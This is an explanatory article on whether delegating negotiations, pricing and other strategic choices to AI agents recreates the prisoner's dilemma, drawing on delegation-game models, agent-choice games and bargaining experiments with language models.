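# Delegating strategic decisions to AI agents: when the prisoner's dilemma returns and what it costs

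## The prisoner's dilemma and what delegation changes

Delegating to an AI agent means letting an AI system make choices for a person or firm, such as which offer to accept, what price to charge, or when to walk away from a negotiation. Consumers can already use such agents. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google dropped the fee for its Gemini assistant's task mode in six countries, and that US users can have it pay by card and, in all but five states, phone businesses. Meta and OpenAI are also rolling out shopping agents, according to *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (Marketplace, 2026), though some retailers, including Amazon, block these agents.

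Economists expect markets in which AI agents deal with each other to bring both savings and new problems. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) lists lower costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also congestion and obscured prices, and leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. The net effect could be negative if delegation creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses the agent or instructions that serve it best and both end up worse off than if neither had done so.

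### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, studied the game now called the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker, another mathematician, then supplied the story about prisoners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and tells each that if only one confesses, that one will go free and the other will serve a long sentence. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both fare worse than if both had stayed silent. Staying silent is called cooperation, and confessing is called defection.

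With numbers in place of prison terms (A's payoff first in each cell, higher is better), the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A is selling a used bicycle, B wants it, and each has an AI agent haggle for them. An agent cooperates by being open about the bicycle's faults or about how much B is willing to pay, and defects by bluffing. Two open agents quickly settle on a price that suits both A and B. An agent that bluffs against an open one takes nearly all the gain from the trade. When both bluff, they waste time and many of their deals fall through.

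If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, so defection is what game theorists call a dominant choice. A can work this out without knowing B's payoffs. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get a combined 2, when they would have got 6 if both had cooperated.

An agent is the AI system that makes the strategic choice, and a principal is the person or firm it acts for. The numbers in the table are the payoffs to the principals, A and B, because they keep the gains and bear the losses. The base game is the interaction that the agents play, which here is the haggling over the bicycle.

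A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the table. A player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement that helps both players, but neither can bring it about alone.

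Social welfare is the sum of the payoffs of everyone counted. For A and B, it is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect. Some papers use the average instead, including *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), a formal model of principals whose agents meet. The average gives 3, 2.5 and 1. Welfare loss is the best attainable social welfare minus the welfare the players reach. The best attainable total here is 6 rather than 10, because no cell of the table gives both players 5, so the welfare loss from mutual defection is 4. The price of anarchy compares the best attainable welfare with the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, often as a ratio, which here is 6 to 2, or 3.

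The order of the payoffs is enough to produce the dilemma, but the welfare lost depends on their sizes, so a prisoner's dilemma can do little harm. If the 1s in the table were 2.9s, defection would still be dominant and mutual defection would still be worse for both players, but the welfare loss would shrink from 4 to 0.2.

The converse mistake is also easy to make, because total welfare can fall below its maximum without a prisoner's dilemma. Sourbut and colleagues describe two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both pick the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is dominant (3 against 2 if the other car is there, 6 against 0 if it is not), so both cars take it, for a total of 6. Splitting up would raise the total to 8, but the car on the beach road would get 2 instead of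 3, so this would not be a Pareto improvement. If the passengers want what their cars pursue, the one on the beach road would have good reason to object to splitting up.

All of this depends on who is in the sum. Let A and B be two shops, and let cooperation mean keeping prices high. The shops together gain 4 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation; if their customers lose more than 4, a count that includes the customers favours defection. Published models draw the line in different places. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, a 2025 paper on pricing, *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025)

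Equating the market price with social welfare counts the sellers and leaves out the people who pay them. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz add up the payoffs of the principals who choose agents. They concede that what helps those principals can hurt outsiders such as tool providers and model developers, and suggest modelling the outsiders as players when the effect is significant.

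### When the same players meet again

Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not always defect during their hundred rounds. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of Flood's report and described a strategy that can sustain cooperation when the game has no fixed end. Under this strategy, now called grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

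Whether the threat works depends on how much the future counts. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. One can equally read δ as the probability that there will be a next round. Against a grim-trigger player, the two options are worth:

Cooperating forever yields a total discounted payoff of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now yields 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

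Cooperation holds when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

That threshold is low, since a continuation probability of 1/2 means the game lasts only two rounds on average. Milder punishment raises it. Under tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, a player could alternate between defecting and cooperating and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation yields at least as much only when δ is at least 2/3. A larger temptation also raises the threshold. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that economists commonly read a higher threshold as a sign that cooperation will be harder to reach.

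Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If B will defect in every round whatever A does, A can do no better than defect in every round too, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. Many mixtures of cooperation and defection can also be equilibria. If both players know which round is the last, the standard argument predicts that they will defect in every round. They will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so the threat of defection then cannot deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. People rarely play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that behaviour in long games of fixed length differs little from behaviour in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

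For delegated choices, then, it matters a good deal whether the same parties will meet again. Two firms whose pricing agents face each other every day have a δ close to 1. The buyer and seller of a used bicycle will probably never deal again, so their δ is close to 0. Punishment also requires an agent to recognise its counterpart and record what that counterpart did last time.

### Where delegation can create or remove a dilemma

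When a principal can delegate play of the base game to an agent, the principal must also decide whether to delegate, which agent to choose, and what instructions to give it. A dilemma can arise or disappear in any of these decisions, as well as in the base game itself.

Delegation by itself doesn't change the base game. An agent that faithfully pursues A's payoff faces the same payoffs A would have faced, so defection is still dominant. The game changes only when agents can make moves that people can't, for example if a program can bind itself to a rule and let the other side inspect that rule before either acts.

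Choosing an agent is a strategic move, because how well A's agent does depends on which agent B sends. Principals make this move in the agent-choice game, where they choose or instruct their agents before the agents play. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives an idea of how much the choice matters. Agents bargained over the real belongings of 69 employees with no human intervention, and in the run that counted they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, participants randomly received one of Anthropic's Claude models, either the stronger Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller in both cases. On average, Opus got $2.68 more for an item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer.

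A higher price only moves money from buyer to seller, so these gaps are not in themselves a welfare loss. But suppose the stronger model cost each principal an extra $1 per deal and the two average effects were additive. The seller would then gain $1.68 by upgrading and the buyer $1.45, whatever the other did. If both upgraded, the price effects would nearly cancel, leaving the seller 77 cents worse off and the buyer $1.23 worse off than if both had kept the weaker model. The choice of agent would then be a prisoner's dilemma, even though the bargaining itself need not be one.

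The $1 fee is invented, and Opus users also closed about two more deals each than Haiku users, a benefit that could outweigh a fee. People also may not feel the incentive to upgrade. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run.

Instructions mattered much less in the same experiment. Participants who told their agents to bargain hard were no more likely to sell, and they did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices. This was a friendly market among colleagues, so it is weak evidence about firms with money at stake.

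Changing what an agent pursues can alter its play. Suppose A tells its agent to treat each point for B as worth w points to A. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5; against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w. Once w exceeds 2/3, cooperation is the better choice in both cases. If both principals give this instruction, they get 3 each and the dilemma in the base game is gone. But if only A gives it, A gets 0 and B gets 5, and if neither does, they get 1 each. These payoffs match the original table, with generous and selfish instructions in place of cooperation and defection, so the principals now face the same dilemma when choosing instructions.

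A designer who controls every agent does not have this problem. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) reports simulations in which an extra term in the agents' reward led them to take turns even at very low discount factors and cut costs by about 25% in one scenario. Separate principals would each have to want to add that term to their own agent's reward.

Researchers have described the decision to delegate at all both as the cooperative move and as the defecting one. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiations among several parties, handing the bargaining over to an AI delegate helped the other parties at least as much as the person who did it. The paper calls the resulting reluctance to delegate a "social dilemma of adoption". But by the paper's account, delegators also gain, and people hold back because they are uncomfortable giving up control. This is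 not a prisoner's dilemma if only trading gains count. It becomes one only if the discomfort outweighs the delegator's own gain but is smaller than what each party gains when all of them delegate.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reverses this. In its version, a player cooperates by delegating selectively and checking the output when necessary, and defects by delegating as much as possible and accepting whatever looks good enough.

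Delegating can also remove the temptation to abandon a rule halfway through, because the principal fixes the agent's rule in advance. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated group dilemma in which picking a ready-made agent was the most beneficial option in the long run. It also warns that highly unequal results could discourage people from delegating, even where delegation would help most.

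## Why loyal agents inherit the dilemma

A loyal agent, one that wants exactly what its principal wants, defects in a prisoner's dilemma just as its principal would. Principals can also lose out because their agents are disloyal or make mistakes, and it is harder to tell how much of the loss comes from each source. Sourbut and colleagues built a model, the delegation game, that separates them.

### One game for the agents, another for the principals

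In a delegation game, each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. Every combination of the agents' choices determines the payoffs the agents pursue and the payoffs the principals receive. If the agents are loyal, each agent's payoffs express the same preferences as its principal's.

The two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a beach road show how the sets can come apart. The cars care about speed and comfort, but their passengers have tastes of their own:

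| Road of first car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Both cars take the motorway, and the passengers get a total of 5. That total would be 10 if the first car took the beach road, because its passenger likes the scenery, and 6 if the second car did. The cars' own payoffs don't reflect this difference, since they total 8 in either case.

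The passengers don't face a prisoner's dilemma. If they drove themselves, the first could take the beach road and the second the motorway, and neither would gain by switching. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, but a fragile one, since neither passenger would lose by leaving it. Most of the trouble arises because the first car has the wrong objective.

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control problems, in which an agent fails to serve its principal, from cooperation problems, in which agents fail to work well together. Either kind can stem from what the agents want (alignment) or how well they pursue it (capability). This gives four things to measure, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

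### The four measures

**Individual alignment (IA)** is the similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's. One can't compare the raw payoffs, because multiplying them all by ten or adding three to each leaves the preferences unchanged. So the first step is to subtract a central value from each set of payoffs and divide by the size, m, of what remains. If u′ is the agent's rescaled payoffs and û′ the principal's, then

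IA = 1 − ½ m(û′ − u′).

In the car example, the central value is the midpoint of the payoff range, and m is the largest distance between any payoff and that midpoint. The first car's payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0 become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1. Its passenger's payoffs of 2, 3, 4 and 3 become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between the car's and passenger's values is 4/3, in the outcome the passenger likes best, so IA is 1/3. For the second car, the largest gap is 1/3 and IA is 5/6.

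**Individual capability (IC)** is how close an agent acting on its own comes to the best reply to the others' play. If ε is the share of the attainable range that the agent fails to capture, its payoff is

worst reply + (1 − ε)(best reply − worst reply),

and IC = 1 − ε. When the other car is on the motorway, a car gets 3 by joining it and 2 by taking the beach road. A car that picks the motorway nine times out of ten averages 2.9, so its IC is 0.9.

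**Collective alignment (CA)** is how far the agents want the same things as each other. Let μ be the agents' combined payoffs, rescaled in the same way. Then

CA = 1 − the weighted average of m(μ − u′) over all agents,

where agents with larger payoffs get more weight. Each car's largest gap from μ is 2/3, so CA is 1/3. Low collective alignment limits what any amount of cooperation can achieve. The cars' average payoff would be 6 if each could have the motorway to itself, but the best they can actually reach is 4.

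**Collective capability (CC)** is how much the agents gain by working together. Let w* be the best average payoff the agents can attain, w(0) the average in their worst Nash equilibrium, and w(ε) the worst average they might reach when each makes errors of up to its own ε. The agents have a collective capability of CC if they reach at least

w(ε) + CC × (w* − w(0)).

The cars' total is 6 in equilibrium and 8 at best, so a CC of ½ guarantees them a total of 7, but it guarantees the passengers much less. If the cars' total is exactly 7, the passengers' total can be as low as 5.5 or as high as 9.1, depending mainly on which car tends to take the beach road.

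Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of these measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so making agents more loyal does not, in general, make them better at cooperating with each other.

### Perfect loyalty and almost total loss

In the standard dilemma, perfectly loyal and capable agents both defect, so A and B average 1 instead of 3. That loss of 2 is 2/5 of the range between the lowest payoff, 0, and the highest, 5.

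That share makes the result look milder than it is, because no outcome gives both principals 5 or both 0. Their average payoff can only range from 1 to 3, so the loyal agents have reached the outcome with the lowest average.

The loss can also be much larger as a share of the full range. Sourbut and colleagues prove, in their Lemma 2, that a two-player game with two choices each can have perfect individual alignment, perfect individual capability and a single equilibrium, and still lose as close to the whole range as one likes. Their proof uses a family of prisoner's dilemmas, with x anywhere between 0 and 1:

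| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1 − x/2, 1 − x/2 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | x/2, x/2 |

Payoffs run from 0 to 1. Mutual cooperation gives each principal 1 − x/2 on average and mutual defection gives x/2, so defecting lowers each principal's average payoff by 1 − x when both sides do it. If x is 0.02, each principal averages 0.01 instead of 0.99.

An agent in this game gains x/2 by defecting, whatever the other agent does. As x shrinks, this gain shrinks too, but the loss from mutual defection grows. When x is 0.02, each agent defects to gain 0.01 points, and together they lose nearly all of what they would have earned by cooperating.

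The extreme cases are therefore fragile, because an agent that ignored payoff differences of a hundredth would have no reason to defect. Repetition would also make cooperation easier to sustain. Under grim trigger, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation falls from 1/2 in the standard table to 0.01/0.99 when x is 0.02, so a chance of about one in a hundred of meeting again is enough. The lemma proves that loyalty doesn't guarantee protection against near-total loss, but it isn't evidence that such losses are common.

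Agents whose interests nearly coincide are not guaranteed to do better either. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each name a price for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower price, adding a small bonus for whoever named it and subtracting a small penalty from the other. Each wants to undercut the other by one step, and the undercutting continues down to the lowest price allowed.

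Sourbut and colleagues use a version with k possible prices and payoffs between 0 and 1. The travellers' payoffs differ by at most 3/(k + 1), which is 0.03 with 99 prices. Yet the only equilibrium loses about 98% of the range. As k grows, both collective alignment and the loss approach 1.

### Adding up the sources of loss

The main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' welfare loss. With ŵ for the principals' average payoff and ŵ* for the best average they could attain, it reads:

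ŵ* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(w(0) − w(ε)) + r(1 − CC)(w* − w(0)) + R

Each part of the right-hand side has its own cause.

- The misalignment term, (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ), grows as agents' preferences drift from their principals'. Here n is the number of principals, Mᵢ is the size of principal i's payoffs after centring, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures gaps between payoffs (it is 1 in the car example).
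- The error term, r(w(0) − w(ε)), is the extra harm that individual mistakes can do. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units.
- The cooperation term, r(1 − CC)(w* − w(0)), is the gap between the agents' worst equilibrium and their best outcome, less whatever part of it they close by working together.
- The weighting term, R, arises when the agents' payoffs exaggerate some principals' interests relative to others'. It vanishes if every agent's payoffs stand in the same proportion to its principal's.

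For loyal and capable agents in the standard table, the misalignment and error terms are zero. The agents' payoffs are the principals' payoffs, so r is 1 and R is 0. The only remaining term is (1 − CC)(3 − 1). Agents that never cooperate have a CC of 0, so the ceiling on the loss is 2, which equals the actual loss.

The car example has a different make-up. The figures below are averages per principal, for cars that each choose their best road independently, with r set to 2/3:

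| | Two cars | Loyal agents in the standard dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 2.33 | 0 |
| Errors | 0 | 0 |
| Failure to cooperate | 0.67 | 2 |
| Unequal weighting | 0.67 | 0 |
| **Ceiling on the loss** | **3.67** | **2** |
| **Actual loss** | **2.5** | **2** |

Better control would lower the upper limit for the cars more than any other change, but it would not help A and B, who already control their agents perfectly.

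The theorem only gives an upper bound, so the loss can be low even when the bound is high. Suppose A and B each tell their agent to value both principals' points equally. Both agents then cooperate, and the loss is zero. But these agents maximise the sum of the payoffs, so they are not loyal in the model's sense. With the rescaling from the car example, each agent's individual alignment is only 1/4, and the bound's misalignment term alone is 7.5, more than the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the table.

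Sourbut and colleagues say that solving all four problems is generally both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. It is necessary only if one wants to guarantee good outcomes, since some kinds of disloyalty can remove a dilemma, provided both principals accept the disloyalty.

### Small errors and unequal weights

In the standard dilemma, mistakes don't make things worse on average, because mutual defection is already the worst joint outcome. If each agent cooperates by accident one time in ten, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.29.

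Other games are less forgiving. In their Lemma 5, Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any level of error, however small, there is a game in which flawless agents would reach the ideal outcome and slightly flawed ones can lose almost everything. Here is a game of that kind, with payoffs to the agent that chooses the row:

| | Other picks plan 1 | Other picks plan 2 | Other picks plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
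| **Plan 1** | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Plan 2** | 0 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| **Plan 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan 1 is always best, and two flawless agents would get 1 each. If both settle on plan 2, each gets 0.009, which is 90% of what it could get by switching alone. Each agent's mistake looks small given what the other is doing, but two agents with an individual capability of 0.9 can end up with less than 1% of what was available.

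Many games are not like this. If every outcome that slightly flawed agents might settle on is close to a true equilibrium, the extra loss is also small.

Even loyal agents that make no errors and cooperate perfectly don't always maximise the principals' welfare. They will reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, where no principal can be made better off without making another worse off. But there can be many such outcomes, and which one the agents pick depends on how they weigh the principals against each other.

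Suppose A's agent multiplies every payoff by ten. Its preferences are still exactly A's, so its individual alignment is still 1. Mutual cooperation is now worth 30 to A's agent and 3 to B's, a total of 33. If A's agent defects while B's cooperates, the total is 50. Agents that maximise their combined score will choose that outcome, which gives A 5 and B nothing, so the principals' total is 5 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation. Any factor above 1.5 has the same effect.

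B would have been better off with an agent that defected, so B has little reason to accept cooperation on these terms. Sourbut and colleagues do not say which weights agents will use. They say the weights could come from principals' instructions or from the rates at which goods trade for each other, and may or may not be fair.

### What the simulations add

Sourbut and colleagues also checked their results on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, and drew 25 games at each step, each with about ten outcomes. They then averaged the principals' welfare over all the outcomes that agents with the given capabilities might reach. Welfare rose with each of the four measures.

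They conclude that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, and suggest that coordination is easy when there are few outcomes. One of their reasons is that the principals could attain more when their collective alignment was higher. The other is that welfare rose more gradually as individual alignment increased, which seems to point the other way.

Further runs used games with up to about a thousand outcomes and fixed the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The overall pattern held, but the theorem's upper bound was looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. In a separate set of 100,000 simulated games, uneven weights could reduce the principals' welfare even when the agents were loyal and did as well as possible by their own payoffs.

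These simulations are weak evidence about real agents. No AI system played the games. The program worked out which outcomes were consistent with a given collective capability, and a higher value by definition rules out the outcomes that are worst for the agents, so it is unsurprising that the principals benefited on average. The games were also random, so the results don't show how often shopping or pricing agents will meet a prisoner's dilemma. The agents did not randomise between choices, because no known method finds all the near-equilibria of large games when agents randomise.

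The four quantities are also hard to measure in practice. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer who knows the payoffs of some outcomes can compare what agents and principals want. To judge capability, the observer must also know what the agents could have done instead. Two agents that always defect might be unable to cooperate, or might never have had the means. Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that the observer sees the agents act both alone and together, and even then they obtain only upper limits on capability.

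### Cooperation as a change of game

The theorem suggests that the remedy for loyal agents is to raise their collective capability (CC). In the standard table, raising CC from 0 to 1 lifts the average payoff from 1 to 3. But CC measures only how much welfare the agents obtain together, not how they obtain it. They could do so through communication, norms, institutions or binding commitments.

In a one-off dilemma, it is hard to see what would make two loyal agents cooperate, since each could still gain 2 for its principal by defecting. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that in a true prisoner's dilemma "the 'only thing to do'" is to defect, so defection is trivially the cooperative action as well. Agents with better cooperative abilities would not have been in a true dilemma to begin with.

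On this view, the table lists everything the agents can do and all the outcomes that result. If they can do something more, the table is wrong and they are playing a different game. For example, if the game is repeated, a single-round table is wrong because it leaves out the payoffs of later rounds.

Some additions don't help. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of a shared signal that agents can observe before they choose. A signal such as a traffic light is useful when drivers only need to agree on who goes first, but it doesn't change the choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by defecting whatever the signal shows. The two cars would both take the motorway whether the light was red or green. An addition changes what loyal agents do only if it changes what they gain by defecting or lets one agent's choice depend on the other's.

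A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by making agents better at pursuing their principals' interests. If A's agent cooperated unconditionally, A could fairly call it disloyal.

### Relaxing the model's assumptions

Sourbut and colleagues suggest extending the model to games that unfold over time, to principals who share agents or have several, and to principals who act themselves. Later papers study some of these situations, but they use their own models and do not build on the four measures.

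*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers one supervising AI system, the principal, that hands subtasks to several specialised agents. The supervisor loses out when the agents hold private information or pursue their own goals. With only one principal, there is no rival to defect against, so any loss is closer to a control problem than to a prisoner's dilemma.

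A principal can also benefit from using several agents. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), one user consults several AI systems, none of which has to share her goals. If some weighted mix of their payoffs is within ε of hers, apart from a constant, and a further technical condition holds, her expected payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a single, perfectly aligned system would give her. But these systems all deal with the same user, so the guarantee does not extend to A and B, whose agents serve opposing sides.

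*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models a game in which each of two agents can either act directly or defer to a human, who then picks the action. The paper examines when deferring is the only equilibrium. In a true dilemma between two principals, letting them correct their agents would not help, because each principal would switch a cooperating agent to defecting.

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) lets principals choose what they tell their agents. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood leave out both that choice and the choice of which agent to send in response to the other side's agent.

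## Choosing which agent to send

A loyal agent defects in the standard dilemma because its principal would. A and B could avoid this by sending agents that also care about the other side, but only if each wants to send one. Choosing which agent to send can itself be another prisoner's dilemma, this time between A and B.

### A caring agent or a selfish one

In a single round of the standard dilemma, an agent that values each point for the other principal as much as w points for its own principal always cooperates if w exceeds 2/3. Choosing between this caring agent and a selfish one is like choosing between generous and selfish instructions, because the principals face the original payoffs again. Both therefore send selfish agents and get a total of 2 points, instead of the 6 they would get with two caring agents.

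Sending an agent that cares a bit less doesn't help. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w to the agent and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the agent cooperates once w exceeds 1/4. An agent with w between 1/4 and 2/3 does the opposite of what it expects from the other side, so it cooperates with a selfish agent and takes advantage of a caring one. If two agents with a w of 1/2 meet and neither knows what the other will do, each cooperates with probability 2/3 in equilibrium, and their principals average about 2.56. Either principal could then get 5 by switching to an agent that the other side knows to be selfish.

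A selfish agent is a best reply to every agent of this kind. If the other agent's w is below 1/4, it always defects, and the most anyone can get against a defector is 1. If its w is above 1/4, it cooperates with a selfish agent, whose principal then gets 5, the highest payoff in the standard table.

Caring agents are easy to exploit because their concern for the other side doesn't depend on how that side behaves. Agents that retaliate, or that cooperate only with agents like themselves, would give their principals different payoffs.

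### A contract and a pricing tool

*Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes a general version of the agent-choice game, called the agent design game. Each principal picks from a set of available agents, which can differ in their underlying model, prompt, tools or training. Each combination of agents gives each principal an expected payoff, minus the cost of that principal's agent. These payoffs already include the effects of the agents' interaction, so one can analyse the choice of agents as a one-shot game.

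In their main example, two agents bargain over a contract. A can send a strong, costly model or a cheap one. B has the same choice and can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The table gives A's payoff first and the total in brackets:

| | A sends the strong model | A sends the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **B: strong model, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 (8.14) | 4.84, 2.24 (7.08) |
| **B: cheap model, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 (8.22) | 4.62, 3.85 (8.47) |
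| **B: strong model with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 (7.46) | 4.05, 2.36 (6.41) |
| **B: cheap model with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 (7.55) | 3.90, 3.90 (7.80) |

A's dominant choice is the cheap model, and B's is the cheap model with the tool. The only equilibrium therefore gives them 3.90 each, a total of 7.80. Both would prefer the top left cell, where they use strong models without the tool and get a total of 8.14. If those were the only two options on each side, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, though a lopsided one, since B would gain 0.33 from the switch to strong models and A only 0.01.

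The highest total payoff, 8.47, comes from two cheap models without the tool. Moving there from the equilibrium would raise A's payoff from 3.90 to 4.62 but lower B's from 3.90 to 3.85, so the move is not a Pareto improvement, and B would have no reason to agree to it without compensation.

The formulas behind the table show why B wants the tool. When both models are cheap, the tool adds 0.24 to the contract's value and costs 0.91, but it also shifts about 8% of the contract's value from A to B. As a result, B gains 0.05 and A loses 0.72. According to the numbers in an appendix to the example, total surplus before costs is highest when both sides use strong models and B adds the tool, and total surplus after costs is highest in the 8.47 cell. The appendix contradicts these numbers when it says that the 8.14 outcome maximises total surplus.

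The welfare loss is 0.67, or about 8% of the best total, and it is sensitive to the tool's price. If the tool cost 6% more, B would stop using it, and the principals would end up in the 8.47 cell on their own. The loss also depends on counting only A and B. If the tool's price were pure profit for its seller and the count included the seller, the equilibrium would total 8.71, more than any other cell in the table.

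### Thirteen models at the bargaining table

Madmon and Tennenholtz invented those payoffs to illustrate a point. In a May 2026 revision, they added a second game with payoffs estimated from actual bargaining between AI agents.

The data come from the bargaining games in *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which 13 language models played as Alice or Bob. The two players take turns proposing how to split $100, $10,000 or $1 million, starting with Alice. Each round of delay can shrink the money's value to a player by up to 20%, and both get nothing if they never agree. The 384 versions of the game also vary in whether players know how much the other side loses from delay, whether they can send messages, and whether they have 12 rounds or a large, unspecified number.

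The models played about 33,700 of these games, about 200 for each of the 169 pairings. Not every pairing played every version, so comparing raw averages would have been misleading. Shapira and colleagues used a linear regression to separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of the version. They report each pairing's payoffs relative to the mean outcome.

Madmon and Tennenholtz treat these estimates as the payoffs of a game in which Alice and Bob each choose a model. In the only Nash equilibrium, Alice sends Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob sends Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice's payoff is about 0.047 and Bob's is about 0.026, for a total of 0.073.

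That total measures how far the two principals together are above the mean outcome, not a share of the money, so choosing agents selfishly works out better here than an average pairing. It is still below the best attainable total. Madmon and Tennenholtz compute a scheme of recommendations and vouchers on the same data that reaches about 0.095, so the welfare loss is at least 0.022.

Alice has no dominant choice, so this game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. She does best with Claude 3.5 Sonnet if Bob sends Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with Mistral Large if he sends Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral Large ranks only 11th of the 13 models in her role overall.

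There are several reasons not to read much into this particular equilibrium:

- The models all date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old.
- The payoffs leave out what it costs to run each model.
- The differences between models are small. On average, 12 of the 13 are within 0.03 of each other when playing Alice. Her payoff in a single game typically differs from the regression's prediction by about 0.13, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.01 for a pairing with 200 games. Chance may have helped decide which pairing is the equilibrium.
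- The payoffs are averages over all 384 versions. They suit a principal who must pick one agent for every kind of bargaining, but one who knows that there is a deadline, say, could choose a model for that case.

The choice of model also depends on the type of game. When the same 13 models haggle over the price of a product instead of splitting a sum, the game has two equilibria in which each side chooses a single model, and neither involves a Claude model.

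Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, avoid some of the averaging by using the GLEE data to build a separate game for each set of market rules, such as a deadline with messages allowed. They then add a regulator, who picks the rules that lead to the fairest or most efficient equilibrium, and examine what happens when one more model becomes available.

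A new model can change what each principal gets even if neither uses it. In one example, Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50 before the new model arrives. Under the existing rules, Alice would adopt it and the split would become less fair. The regulator therefore switches to other rules, under which neither side uses the new model, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Across more than 50,000 simulated releases, many helped one principal and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model.

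### Which agents survive when users copy success

Principals can reach an equilibrium without calculating it, by copying whatever works for other people. Evolutionary game theory models this with a population of agents in which the types that earn more become more common.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, applied this idea to the standard dilemma, with the same payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain language, 25 of each for each of three styles of prompt. They turned the strategies into programs and had them play each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. With ChatGPT-4o and the simplest prompt, an agent earned the following per round:

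| | Against a cooperative agent | Against an aggressive agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative agent** | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| **Aggressive agent** | 2.09 | 1.81 |

The cooperative agent is the better choice against a cooperative one, and the aggressive agent is better only against another aggressive one, so choosing between these two types is not a prisoner's dilemma. The caring agents above cooperated unconditionally, but most of these cooperative programs started by cooperating and then roughly copied the other side's last move, so exploiting them soon stopped being worthwhile. There are now two equilibria. If all principals send aggressive agents, they are still stuck and each loses 1.19 per round, but if all send cooperative agents, none has a reason to switch.

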